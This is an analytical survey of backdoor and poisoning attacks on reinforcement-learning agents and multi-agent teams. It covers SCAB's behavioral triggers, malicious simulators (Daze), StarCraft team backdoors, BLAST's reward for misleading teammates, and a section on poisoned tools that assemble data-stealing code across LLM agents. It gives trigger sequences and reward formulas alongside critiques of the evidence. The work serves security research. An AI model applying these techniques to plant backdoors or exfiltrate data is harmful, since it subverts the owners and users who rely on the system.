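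They give a one-round example. The partner plays *a* or *b*. The learner can also play *a* or *b*, and gets 1 if it matches the partner and 0 if it doesn't, or it can pass and get a fixed amount $r$, which is less than 1. The attacker wants the learner to pass. If the partner plays *a* with probability $p$, the learner's three choices are worth

$$V(a) = p, \qquad V(b) = 1 - p, \qquad V(\text{pass}) = r$$

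One of the first two actions is always worth at least 0.5. With $r = 0.6$, the attacker can succeed by having the partner toss a coin, which makes passing 0.1 better than either. With $r = 0.4$, no partner policy will make the learner pass. An attacker who could rewrite the rewards would raise $r$ above 1.

For larger games, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Attacks that can change rewards without limit are always possible.

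Their partner chooses its move from the current state alone. SCAB's partner has more influence because it remembers what the learner has just done and reacts to it. Suppose that the one-round game repeats, $r$ is 0.4, and the partner normally plays *a*. The learner already gets the maximum of 1 in every round, so the partner can't offer it more for passing, but it can punish it for refusing. If the partner chooses its moves by coin toss for two rounds whenever the learner refuses to pass, refusing earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 on average over three rounds. Passing once and then matching the partner twice earns 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4. The attack that was impossible in one round now works, but only through the threat of punishment.

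### Results in three Atari games

The earlier comparison of networks with and without memory comes from Liu and colleagues' tests of SCAB in Pong, Boxing and Surround at a poisoning rate of 3%. In Boxing, two players score by landing punches. In Surround, each player leaves a wall behind them as they move, and whoever hits a wall loses the point.

The attack was most successful against the PPO learner with an LSTM in Boxing, at 91.3%, compared with 35.0% for the CNN. BackdooRL, whose attacker controls all of training, reached 93.6% in the same test, so full control added only about two percentage points in this most favorable case.

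The published summaries draw mainly on this case. The abstract on the ICML page accurately gives a "peak" success rate above 90%, but the summary for general readers omits "peak" and says that the backdoor can be activated over 90% of the time. Only one of the twelve combinations of game, learning method and network passed 90%. The average was about 43% for the six combinations whose networks had no memory and 72% for the six with an LSTM. Some responses will also occur by chance, so Liu and colleagues trained learners without poisoning as a baseline.

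Success rates also varied within the published results. For one pairing of trigger and response, Liu and colleagues report 67.3% in one table and 39.7% in another. The first figure matches their main result for Surround with PPO and no memory. The gap may come from different settings, variation between training runs or an error in the tables. Whatever the cause, differences of a few points, such as the one between SCAB and BackdooRL in Boxing, should not be given much weight.

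Liu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's advantage to the delay before the gift, which soon exceeds the ten frames that each network receives. A few steps into the gift, the start of the trigger is no longer in those frames, and a network without memory must connect the easy points to a trigger that is missing from its input. Discounting is unlikely to be the main reason for the LSTM's advantage, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a gift worth 3 that arrives 20 steps late is still worth about 2.5, well above the loss of 1 in the example.

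The variation between games is harder to explain. With an LSTM, the trigger worked 39% to 48% of the time in Pong but more than 80% in the other two games. Perhaps a still paddle is too common in Pong to be a reliable sign of a gift, while a boxer that freezes stands out. This explanation doesn't fit Surround very well, since a player there that gives no command keeps moving in a straight line, which is normal.

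To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues had the opponent perform triggers during 30% of the steps, far more often than in training. In Boxing, the return of the PPO learner with an LSTM fell from 82.6 to 13.1, a drop of 84%. Anyone watching would see the opponent stop moving for almost a third of the bout. If each four-step trigger led to a four-step response 91% of the time, the learner would spend about another 27% of the bout on those responses.

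Even then, the return of 13.1 is positive, so the attacker removed most of the backdoored boxer's lead, but the boxer still landed more punches than it took on average. BackdooRL's agents keep failing after a single trigger, whereas a SCAB learner makes a few bad moves and recovers, so the attacker has to trigger it repeatedly. Brief responses would do more harm where one badly timed move is enough, such as when a car accelerates into a junction, but the Atari experiments don't test such a setting.

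The 3% figure may also understate the poisoning. If the partner has a 3% chance of starting a trigger at each ordinary step, it plays about 32 ordinary steps between triggers. The trigger and the response then take up 8 of every 40 steps, or 20% of training, and the gifts add to that. If 3% is instead the proportion of all steps spent on the trigger itself, the share of unusual play in the owner's training data is much smaller, but still more than 3%.

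### Teams, continuous actions and malicious simulators

In a cooperative game, the partner can't reward the learner by playing badly, because the two share one reward. In Liu and colleagues' cooperative version, the partner instead punishes the learner for refusing to respond. With the same numbers as before, suppose the partner's sabotage after a refusal lowers the shared reward by 3. Refusing is then worth 2 and responding is worth 4, so the learner again gains 2 by responding.

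The owner sees different training scores in the two versions. A competitive learner that has learned the response keeps collecting gifts, so its score overstates its skill. A cooperative learner scores worse at first, but once it responds every time, the partner has no more reason to sabotage the team. After that, only the responses themselves lower the score, each by a small amount.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, also rely on punishment, but their attacker supplies the simulator instead of a partner. Simulators such as MuJoCo often take an action and return only the next state, while the learner's owner calculates the reward in separate code. The attack, called Daze, therefore works without reading or changing any reward. The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the state it returns. If the learner doesn't then take the action the attacker wants,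 the simulator ignores its commands and carries out at least two random moves instead. After the second and each later one, the random moves continue with a probability that the attacker sets. At 0.8, there are six random moves on average.

If the learner does take the wanted action, the simulator instead carries out the kind of move the learner would have chosen without the trigger. The learner therefore loses no reward by obeying during training, even if the wanted action would be disastrous in reality. The table compares the three methods using the example's numbers, with a punishment of 3 for refusing.

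| Attack | Respond after the trigger | Refuse after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SCAB, competitive | 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 | 5 |
| SCAB, cooperative | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Daze | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

SCAB's attacker has to know what the learner is rewarded for, which is usually clear from the rules of a competitive game. Daze requires only that random actions do worse than deliberate ones, which is true in almost any task worth training for. But its attacker must control what the learner observes and how the learner's actions take effect, and an agent that only plays against the learner doesn't have that control.

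Rathbun and colleagues transferred their attack to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, and say this is the first backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy to work on real hardware. The robot normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared. This makes it more plausible that a planted response can carry over from simulation to reality. But the trigger was a change to the state, not another agent's behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that a behavioral trigger would also carry over.

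Liu and colleagues also extended SCAB beyond two-player Atari games. Volleyball Pong has four players in two teams, so a competent teammate can get in the way of an agent that is trying to lose. They tested continuous actions in Simple Push, where an agent tries to reach a landmark while its opponent tries to push it away. A learner will almost never produce exactly the continuous action the attacker wants, so the attacker has to decide how close is close enough. Daze measures the largest difference between any component of the learner's action and the same component of the wanted one, and the learner escapes punishment if that difference stays below a threshold.

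### What the owner might notice

SCAB is stealthy only if the learner plays about as well without the trigger as it would have without the attack. In Pong, the average clean return of the PPO learner with a CNN fell from 18.9 without the attack to 15.3 at a poisoning rate of 3%. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the return is the difference in scores, so if the learner won every match, its opponent's average score rose from about 2 points to nearly 6. In another experiment, the clean return fell from −24.4 to −42.7.

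Part of these gaps may come from differences between training runs, since the published success rates vary so much. Still, a 19% loss in Pong is hard to call negligible, particularly for a network that responded to only about a third of the triggers. The owner bears this loss even if no one ever uses the backdoor.

The owner could easily miss the drop in performance, because a learner that averages 15.3 in Pong still wins comfortably. Detecting it would require a comparison, such as with a second learner trained against a partner from another source, and most people download a partner to avoid that kind of work.

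Match length may also reveal the attack. In Surround, the average episode grew 48%, from 1,241 steps to 1,837, at a poisoning rate of only 1%. Liu and colleagues didn't compare episode lengths at the 3% rate of their main experiments, so their comparison doesn't show how visible the full attack would be. An owner who knows how long matches normally last would have a reason to look more closely at the partner. Longer episodes don't prove tampering, though, because two well-matched players can also stay alive for a long time in Surround.

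Inspecting the partner's program might expose the attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the partner must track its state and switch between policies, which requires code outside an ordinary neural network. An owner who accepts only network parameters and runs them with their own code would not run the attack as published. A SCAB attacker could try to hide the code by training one network to imitate it, as Wang and colleagues did in BackdooRL, but this network would have more to learn than theirs did. It would need to count the steps of the trigger, recognize the learner's response and remember how long to keep losing.

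The learner contains none of this code, so an owner who inspects only the finished policy will find a normal network.

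## Must every member of a team carry the backdoor?

Not every member has to carry the backdoor. Researchers have built attacks that put it in every member, poison only one member, or divide it among several policies or programs. The choice affects how much of the training the attacker must control and how likely the trigger is to reach a member that will respond to it.

In a two-player match, the backdoored agent usually has its opponent in view. In the StarCraft battles that most team experiments use, an agent observes only living units within a certain range, so its teammates may miss a trigger entirely. Suppose that a trigger reaches each of eight members with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If one member carries the backdoor, it responds 30% of the time. If all eight carry it, the chance that at least one responds is

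$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

but all eight respond together only about 7 times in 100,000. Real teammates often stay close together, so what they observe is not independent. Still, a backdoor in every member mainly makes it likely that someone responds, and doesn't guarantee that the whole team fails at once.

### A trigger placed in the environment

MARNet (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022) extended backdoor attacks from single agents to cooperative teams. It has three modules: one designs the trigger, one poisons the agents' actions and one alters the reward (Yu and colleagues, *BehaviorGuard*). To create the poisoned training data, the attacker changes the environment directly, and the agents that observe the change take the worst actions suggested by an expert model (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022, *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*).

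The expert model addresses a weakness in *TrojDRL*, where the attacker rewards one chosen action after the trigger. Chen and colleagues point out that this teaches the agent to deviate from its normal behavior, but the deviation may do little harm. In a StarCraft battle, for example, a step to the left can be fatal at one moment and harmless at the next. An expert that knows the game can supply a harmful action for each situation.

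A shared reward makes it harder to train a backdoor into only one member. Suppose three members train with VDN. Only one observes the trigger and takes the bad action, and the attacker adds 3 to the team's reward to encourage it. Because VDN sums the three members' values with equal weight, training raises each value by about 1. The two members that observed nothing unusual learn to overvalue whatever they were doing, and they will carry that error into ordinary play. The attacker therefore has to encourage the bad action without also rewarding the members that missed the trigger.

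MARNet's trigger is a change to the environment rather than a behavior, so someone has to make that change while the team is playing. A pixel patch has the same practical difficulty.

### One member that sets off the others

Chen, Qiu and Zhang used a teammate's behavior as the trigger instead of an altered environment. One member of the team, the triggering agent, performs this behavior, and all the others carry a backdoor that makes them play badly once they have observed it. The triggering agent's policy also has a hidden mode, so the attack changes every policy in the team.

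They assume that a user outsources the training to a cloud platform and that the attacker is a contractor for the platform. The attacker can change the team's rewards and the members' actions during training, but cannot access the parameters or rewrite observations at will. The published procedure seems to need more access than this, including control over much of the training program. It sorts clean and poisoned episodes into separate stores, gives one member's network an extra input and attaches a second network to that member.

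After delivery, the attacker acts only through the triggering agent, which needs a one-bit signal that it may perform the trigger. Without this signal, the agent would always be free to perform the trigger, so its team would always lose and the user would never deploy it. The attacker can send the signal during play or build a timer into the agent.

The main difficulty is choosing when to perform the trigger. If no teammate sees it, the poisoned episode contains ordinary observations, so training on it teaches the teammates to fail in situations where the clean episodes teach them to win. BackdooRL has the same problem when its network misses a trigger. Performing the trigger more often would help but would also make the attack easier to notice.

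Chen and colleagues therefore measure how unusual the teammates' observations become. They use random network distillation, a technique from earlier work on helping agents explore. Two networks each turn an observation $o$ into a list of 64 numbers. The network $\bar{E}$ keeps the random parameters it started with. The attacker trains the other network, $E_\theta$, to reproduce the output of $\bar{E}$, using only observations from episodes without triggers. The distance between the two outputs is then a score for novelty:

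$$r^{obs}(o) = \left\| E_\theta(o) - \bar{E}(o) \right\|_2$$

The score is small for observations that resemble ordinary play, because $E_\theta$ was trained on them, and tends to be larger for others. The attacker could instead replay each moment with and without the trigger and compare the teammates' observations, but many environments can't return to an earlier state, and comparing only the next observation would miss effects that appear several steps later.

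A separate network, the trigger policy, decides at each step whether to perform the trigger ($d_t = 1$) or not ($d_t = 0$). For triggering agent $i$ in a team of $N$, its reward is the average novelty of what the teammates observe next, minus a charge for each trigger:

$$r_t^{tri} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r^{obs}(o_{k,t+1}) - \alpha\, d_t$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the average novelty score in the sampled episodes. If this is 0.2, a trigger that nobody observes incurs a penalty of 0.2 and gains nothing. A trigger that raises the teammates' average novelty by 0.05 for ten steps gains about 0.48 at a discount of 0.99, which outweighs the penalty. The trigger policy therefore learns to reserve its triggers for moments when they will change what the teammates observe.

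This keeps the number of triggers low, but it favors moments when the teammates' observations look least like normal play, and those observations are the easiest for an owner's monitoring software to flag.

The trigger is whatever action the triggering agent's network chooses when its extra input is switched on, rather than a fixed movement such as standing still. The attacker reverses the sign of the team's rewards from the first trigger in an episode onward, so the whole team, including the triggering agent, learns to lose from that point.

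Training starts with a period without triggers, so that the team learns to play well and the novelty score can be fitted to ordinary games. The attacker then allows triggers in half of the episodes. The clean period lasts 4 to 8 million steps in four of the five experiments. For the fifth, Chen and colleagues give 1 million steps but also describe the clean period as the first half of a 20-million-step run, so they probably meant 10 million.

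### How much damage does the triggering agent do alone?

Chen and colleagues trained teams with QMIX on three StarCraft maps, against the game's built-in scripted opponents. The team has three units on the map 3s_vs_3z and eight identical units on 8m. On the third map, MMM, it has seven marines, two heavier marauders and a medivac, an aircraft that heals the others. Chen and colleagues tried each type of unit on MMM as the triggering agent.

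One attack used for comparison was a version of BackdooRL in which the triggering agent performs 5 or 10 trigger actions at a random time. Those teams nearly always won without the trigger, but the trigger often failed to make them lose. Ten actions worked better than five. Another was adapted from INTENT, a 2019 method by Yang and colleagues that reverses the rewards after a trigger at a random step. The adapted version's results varied widely between training runs.

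The attacks in these comparisons differ in more than timing, since the BackdooRL version learns by imitation and the new attack learns from reversed rewards. Chen and colleagues isolated the timing better in another experiment, where they kept their own method but replaced the novelty scores with random numbers. Training became unreliable both with and without the trigger. They did not test MARNet itself but treated INTENT as representative of it, although MARNet takes its bad actions from an expert model.

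The most useful results on who must carry the backdoor are in an appendix, where Chen and colleagues combined clean and backdoored members in one team. The table gives the average return over 128 matches in which the triggering agent had permission to act. The clean team's column is the baseline because that team has no backdoored member to use the permission.

| Map and triggering agent | Clean team | Clean teammates with a backdoored triggering agent | Fully backdoored team |
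|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 |
| 8m | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| MMM, marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 |
| MMM, medivac | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 |

The fully backdoored teams scored within 0.4 points of clean teams on every map without the trigger, but their return fell almost to zero with it. Clean teammates in the same position keep trying to complete the task, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the training plants a backdoor in the teammates.

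The middle column also shows that much of the damage occurs even without backdoored teammates. On 3s_vs_3z, the return fell by 11.83 points when only the triggering agent was backdoored and by 18.66 points when the whole team was, so the lone agent accounts for 63% of the loss. Its share is 65% on MMM with a marauder, 38% on MMM with the medivac, and 54% on 8m, where one backdoored unit out of eight cut the team's return by more than half.

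When no trigger occurred, the same mixed teams scored between 18.59 and 19.16, close to the clean teams, so a poor fit between separately trained members doesn't explain this loss. The more likely cause is that the triggering agent was itself trained on reversed rewards and learned to play badly too. Measuring the trigger's effect purely as a signal would require an agent that performs the trigger and then goes back to helping the team. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

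The appendix table also leaves out the attack's weakest scenario, in which a marine on MMM performs the trigger. In that scenario, the method did only about as well as the BackdooRL version. The novelty of the teammates' observations stayed close to its ordinary level, so the marine hardly changed what they observed. Chen and colleagues advise an attacker to control a unit with more influence on the others, but an attacker who can get only one particular member into a team may not have that choice.

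Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026) add a study of defenses in a later journal article on the attack, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*.

### Poisoning a single member

One4All, an attack Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, needs access to only one member's training. Yu and colleagues describe two techniques, SNPA and TAPA, that poison the team by manipulating a single agent's observations or reward function.

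An attacker who poisons one member still has to choose a trigger that this member will notice. A certain distance to another agent, for example, would be convenient, because the other agent could bring it about by moving and the backdoored agent could recognize it from a single observation, without memory. But units in a battle are always at some distance from each other, so the chosen distance could also occur by accident. If it did so independently in 1% of steps, a match of 100 steps would contain at least one false alarm with probability

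$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Distances change gradually, so accidental triggers would cluster and affect fewer matches than this. The attacker would still have to choose a distance that is rare in ordinary play, or the agent's clean performance would suffer.

An attacker who poisons one member's data could backdoor the whole team if its members share a network. Many cooperative systems use one network for all the agents and give each agent its own observations as input, so training on one member's poisoned experience can affect every member's policy. If each agent has its own network, the backdoor stays in the poisoned agent, although its teammates may still adapt to its behavior during training.

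An attacker can put the backdoor in one member and train that member to bring down the whole team. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) take this approach in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as do Fang and colleagues in the later *BLAST*.

### Dividing the backdoor among shared policies

A policy that carries the whole backdoor may differ visibly from a clean one. Gao, Zou and colleagues try to avoid this by giving each of several attackers only part of the backdoor (*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, 2024).

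Their agents do not play together as a team. Each one trains in its own environment, and at the end of every round the agents share their policies and average them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Each agent then continues its training from the average. Sharing speeds up learning, and the agents don't have to reveal the values they have learned. But every agent also takes in whatever the others have hidden in their policies. In the Co-Trojan attack, each malicious agent contributes a policy with one component of the backdoor, and a benign agent that averages these policies is supposed to end up with the complete backdoor.

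To split the backdoor, the attackers examine how much different features vary across the states that a good policy visits. In an Atari game, for example, the pixels that the ball crosses keep changing, while those in an unused corner stay the same. Gao and colleagues compute the directions of variation, which are the eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ of the states' covariance matrix, and order them from the most variation to the least. The first $d$ directions span the "safe subspace" $E$, which contains most of the variation in ordinary play. The remaining directions span $E^\perp$. The trigger may change the state only in $E^\perp$, where it interferes little with normal behavior.

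The attackers then divide the remaining directions into $N$ groups, one for each attacker:

$$E_i^\perp = \text{span}\left(u_{t_{i-1}+1}, \dots, u_{t_i}\right), \qquad t_0 = d$$

If the whole trigger were *TrojDRL*'s 3×3-pixel patch, three attackers could each train with a different row of it. Each attacker's trigger function $f_i$ changes the state only in its own directions, and the full trigger is the average of these functions, $f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i$.

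Gao and colleagues offer a theorem that the averaged policy accurately approximates any backdoored policy the attackers choose. They assume that ordinary states vary only within a fixed limit along the unused directions. A state with the trigger added must have an average size of at most $B$. The policy must also change smoothly, so that a change in the state alters the action probabilities by at most $L$ times its size. Finally, they assume that the agents' policies converge to one common optimum. From this they derive

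$$\left\| \pi(s + f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(s + f_i) \right\| \le 2LB$$

The first term is the policy the attackers want and the second is the one they get by averaging. The bound is a fixed number that does not shrink with more training rounds or more attackers, and for a useful backdoor it is too loose to guarantee anything. The absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities add up to at most 2. A trigger that turns a nearly certain "left" into a nearly certain "right" changes the probabilities by almost 2, so $L$ times the size of the trigger must be about 2 or more. The trigger can't be much larger than $B$, because it lies in directions where ordinary states have little to cancel it. That makes $2LB$ about 4 or more, so the inequality would hold even if the averaged policy ignored the trigger completely.

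The formula also applies the policy to $N$ separate states, each with one part of the trigger, but the benign agent will receive a single state that contains all the parts. And it averages only backdoored policies. If 2 of 10 participants are attackers and both respond to the trigger with certainty, one round of averaging gives the attackers' action a probability of only 20%, plus whatever the clean policies contribute. Later training might strengthen or erase that response, and the theorem doesn't show which.

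Gao and colleagues introduce the idea with a maze. One attacker trains with an obstacle blocking the left half of the shortest path, and another with an obstacle blocking the right half. Each can still get through, so its policy looks almost normal. A benign agent that learns from both avoids the path altogether, although nothing blocks it in the agent's own maze. It isn't clear why averaging would have this effect. If both attackers' policies still take the short path, each on its open side, the average of their action probabilities should take it too. Because the benign agent makes the detour even when no obstacle is present, the example illustrates plain poisoning better than a backdoor that waits for a trigger.

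The main experiments use the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout the triggered agent misses the ball at important moments, and in Seaquest its submarine dives out of control. Gao and colleagues compared Co-Trojan with the undivided *TrojDRL* attack under strong targeted, weak targeted and untargeted poisoning. They report that in all three cases the trigger lowers the score considerably and the divided attack does about as much damage as the undivided one. They present the results as training curves and give no trigger success rates.

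These experiments are better evidence that a benign agent can assemble a backdoor from parts than the theorem is. They provide less evidence about whether dividing a backdoor makes it harder to find, which is the reason for dividing it. Gao and colleagues argue that a policy with only one part of the backdoor is less destructive and therefore less likely to arouse suspicion, but they didn't run a detector on the separate policies. Both games also have a single player, so no other agent could trigger the backdoor through its actions.

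### Parts hidden in the tools of language-model agents

A divided backdoor has also worked in teams of agents built on large language models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, hid the parts outside the models, in the tools that agents call to query a database or process a file. In their setup, a manager agent breaks a user's request into subtasks, passes these to specialized agents and combines the answers. A poisoned tool does its normal job but adds a concealed piece of code to its output, which the agent that called it stores in memory. After the task, the attacker collects the pieces from the agents' memories and joins them into a working program, such as one that steals private data.

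The attack works only if every supporting piece has appeared exactly once. Zhu and colleagues express this as a product over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of supporting pieces, where $\chi(p)$ is 1 if piece $p$ has appeared once and 0 otherwise:

$$\prod_{p \in \mathcal{C}} \chi(p) = 1$$

A single missing piece makes the product zero, whereas in Gao and colleagues' average, a missing piece would weaken the backdoor but not necessarily disable it.

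Zhu and colleagues say that the pieces become active only when the agents collaborate in a specific sequence, but their formula doesn't require a sequence. Each piece carries a number that lets the attacker sort the pieces afterward, so the agents could apparently call the tools in any order as long as the set is complete.

The attacker needs considerable access. They have to supply the poisoned tools, write a request that steers an agent that holds private data toward a particular tool, and read the agents' memories after the task. An attacker who can read all those memories may find some of the private data there anyway.

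Zhu and colleagues tested the attack in a sandbox with invented data, on two sets of 100 tasks. One set is database work, and the other requires agents for retrieval, analysis, engineering and reporting to cooperate. With five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts. The share of tasks completed correctly changed by between −5 and +3 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 tasks in each set. The original tasks did not set off the attack, so Zhu and colleagues added a subtask to each request to trigger it. The success rates therefore apply to requests written by the attacker and don't show how often an ordinary user would set off the attack by accident.

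In the game experiments, training put the backdoor in a policy's parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained no models and put the harmful part in ordinary program code, triggered by a written request instead of another agent's movements. The language model only has to call the right tools, which may be why five different models gave such similar results. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an attacker could divide a backdoor among the parameters of several language models. The remedy also differs from that for a backdoored game policy, because replacing the language model would leave every part of the attack in place. Removing one poisoned tool that holds a required piece would stop it.

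## How does one backdoored member make its clean teammates fail?

In BLAST, the backdoored member of a StarCraft team walks away from the fight but stays where its teammates can see it. Some of them stop shooting and move to worse positions, and the enemy kills the rest. Fang and colleagues produced this behavior by rewarding the backdoored agent for changing what its teammates do. They extended the 2024 attack by Yu and colleagues, which has the same main trigger but a simpler reward.

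### A trigger made of positions and moves

An enemy unit triggers the backdoor by making certain moves at certain distances from the backdoored agent. Both attacks define the trigger as a pair, $\mathcal{T} = (\Psi, \zeta)$, where $\Psi$ is a formula for where the enemy unit must be, relative to the backdoored agent, at each of several steps, and $\zeta$ is the list of the unit's moves. Each condition in $\Psi$ compares a position with a number, and $\Psi$ joins these conditions with "and", "or" and "if-then-else".

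In the main example, the enemy unit moves west, east, west and east:

| Step | Distance east of the backdoored agent | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 to 9.0 | west |
| 2 | 6.1 to 6.3 | east |
| 3 | 8.8 to 9.0 | west |
| 4 | 6.1 to 6.3 | east |
| 5 | 8.8 to 9.0 | trigger complete |

The unit must also stay within 0.1 of the agent's north-south position throughout. Yu and colleagues give these distances. BLAST gives the ranges as 0.98 to 1.00 and 0.68 to 0.70, which are the earlier numbers divided by nine. Nine is presumably the agent's sight range. If so, the enemy steps in from the edge of the agent's view and then back out.

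The sequence makes accidental triggers much rarer than a single distance would. Suppose an enemy is at the starting distance in 1% of steps and then moves in one of four directions at random. The chance that it makes the right four moves is 1 in $4^4 = 256$, so a match of 100 steps has about a 0.4% chance of an accidental trigger. If the starting distance alone were the trigger, the chance would be 63%.

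The precise distances also make the trigger harder to perform. The enemy unit moves about 2.7 units at a time, but each permitted range is only 0.2 wide, and the backdoored agent's own movement changes the distance too. If the agent takes a step during the trigger, the enemy will probably miss the next range. In the experiments, software looks for an enemy in the starting position, takes control of it for the required moves and returns it to its usual script. A human player would have to match the distances by hand. Fang and colleagues don't report how often a trigger is completed once it has begun.

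The triggers are different on the StarCraft map 3m and in Pursuit, a game in which agents chase evaders across a grid. In Pursuit, an evader moves west, south, east and north, returning to where it started. On 3m, the enemy unit moves west, south and east, which should leave it south of its starting point, but the printed distance formula requires it to be level with the agent again. That could happen only if the agent had also moved south, so anyone rebuilding this trigger would have to guess which part is wrong.

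### Retraining one agent among frozen teammates

The attacker starts with a trained clean team, freezes every policy but one, and retrains that one. This makes the retraining a one-player problem, as it is with a fixed opponent.

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this approach to find the most damaging actions for one member of a StarCraft team. They then altered that member's observations to make it take those actions, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. Their attack required no backdoor, but the attacker had to keep altering the observations during play, whereas BLAST's attacker only has to show the trigger.

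The attacker shows the trigger in each training match with a probability called the poisoning rate, which is 5% in most experiments. The agent earns the ordinary team reward except during the attack period, which begins when the trigger is complete. Poisoned and clean matches go into separate stores, and at a 5% poisoning rate the agent learns from the clean store 95% of the time. Its team wins fewer ordinary matches early in the retraining, but its win rate later recovers almost to its old level.

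### The reward for misleading teammates

During the attack period, BLAST replaces the team reward with

$$r_t = (1 - \lambda)\, r_t^{FS} + \lambda\, r_t^{AD}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The failure-state term, $r^{FS}$, rewards the backdoored agent $k$ for bringing its teammates closer to a recorded bad situation:

$$r_t^{FS} = -\sum_{i \neq k} \left\| \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o_i^{fail} \right\|_2$$

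Here $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the backdoored agent's action, and $o_i^{fail}$ is what that teammate observed in the recorded failure. Suppose an observation contains only a unit's health and its distance from the nearest enemy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recorded failure is (0.1, 0.2). A healthy teammate far from the enemy, at (0.9, 0.8), is then 1 away from the recorded failure. If the backdoored agent draws it closer to the enemy, to (0.9, 0.5), the gap shrinks to about 0.85 and the reward rises by 0.15. Because the agent maximizes future as well as current rewards, it can also gain reward from moves that take several steps to affect its teammates.

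To find the failure observations, the attacker records matches, including some played with random actions, and selects the step with the lowest team reward. Each teammate's observation immediately after that step becomes that teammate's target. As described, this search may not find a failure. In the StarCraft experiments, the team gains reward when enemies lose health or die and when it wins, and receives 0 for a defeat. A step in which nobody hits anything presumably also earns 0, so steps before the fighting starts would tie with the final defeat. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they choose between tied steps, although their results suggest that the targets they used were useful.

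The action-deviation term, $r^{AD}$, counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the backdoored agent did:

$$r_t^{AD} = \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_{i,t+1} \neq a_{i,t+1}\right]$$

The attacker obtains this count by playing the same step twice. The attacker first saves the game state and runs the step with agent $k$ taking the action a clean agent would have taken. The teammates' next actions are the $a_{i,t+1}$. The attacker then restores the saved state, including the memories of the recurrent policies, and repeats the step. The teammates take the same actions as before, but agent $k$ takes the action its backdoored policy chooses. The teammates' next actions in this replay are the $\hat{a}_{i,t+1}$. If the next actions of two of the seven teammates differ between the runs, the term is 2.

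The count works best when a policy always responds to the same observations with the same action, as trained VDN and QMIX policies usually do. MAPPO policies usually sample their actions from learned probabilities. A teammate that shoots with probability 0.7 and moves with probability 0.3 would act differently in the two versions 42% of the time by chance alone. Part of this reward will therefore be noise unless the attacker has MAPPO teammates always take their most probable action.

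The replay also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which Chen, Qiu and Zhang's team attack does not need. BLAST's attacker needs copies of the teammates' policies as well. A contractor who trains the whole team has them, but someone who contributes a single agent to a shared system would have to get them from the other participants. If those participants later retrained their agents, the backdoored agent might no longer be able to mislead them.

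The attacker scales both terms to the range of the ordinary reward before combining them. Suppose that range is 0 to 1, and one action scores 0.6 for moving teammates toward failure and changes the next actions of two of seven teammates. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it earns $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 2/7 \approx 0.44$. Another action scores only 0.2 for failure but changes the next actions of four teammates, so it earns about 0.39. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent would choose the second action because it disturbs more teammates, even though it does them less lasting harm.

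The 2024 attack also counts changed actions, but in place of the failure-state term it reverses the team reward:

$$r_t^{e} = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t$$

If rewards run from 0 to 20, a step that earned the team 15 now earns the backdoored agent 5. This keeps the reward in its usual range, which limits the harm to ordinary play. But the agent can earn a reversed reward just by not firing, since the team then does less damage. BLAST's failure-state term leaves out the backdoored agent's own observations, so it rewards the agent only for what happens to its teammates.

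### Where the idea of one-way influence comes from

Because teammates influence each other, an agent rewarded for being "connected" to its teammates can earn the reward by adapting to them rather than by influencing them. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem for a hostile team member that has no backdoor. Fang and colleagues took the idea of "unilateral" influence from that paper.

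Li and colleagues begin with mutual information, a common measure of how closely two agents' actions are related. Leaving out the current situation, which all the terms share, it is

$$I(a^\alpha; a^\nu) = H(a^\nu) - H(a^\nu \mid a^\alpha)$$

Here $a^\alpha$ is the attacker's action, $a^\nu$ is a teammate's next action and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The attacker can increase the total by making the teammate's behavior more varied, which raises $H(a^\nu)$, or by choosing actions that match what the teammate was about to do anyway, which lowers $H(a^\nu \mid a^\alpha)$. Matching is easier, since the attacker is still learning and the teammates' policies are fixed, but it doesn't harm the team. Li and colleagues therefore drop $H(a^\nu \mid a^\alpha)$ from the attacker's reward. When they restored it in a simulated running task, the attack did worse than an earlier method that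 ignores influence.

The remaining entropy is an unreliable measure of influence because a teammate that acts at random has high entropy whatever the attacker does. In the full attack, Li and colleagues instead reward the attacker for making its teammates more likely to take particular harmful actions, which a second learning agent picks during training.

BLAST uses a replay to check whether a different action by the backdoored agent changes what a teammate does next, and it bases a reward on the result. It does this without an entropy calculation or a second learning agent. The backdoored agent cannot earn this reward by conforming to its teammates, because their next actions would not change if it acted as a clean agent would.

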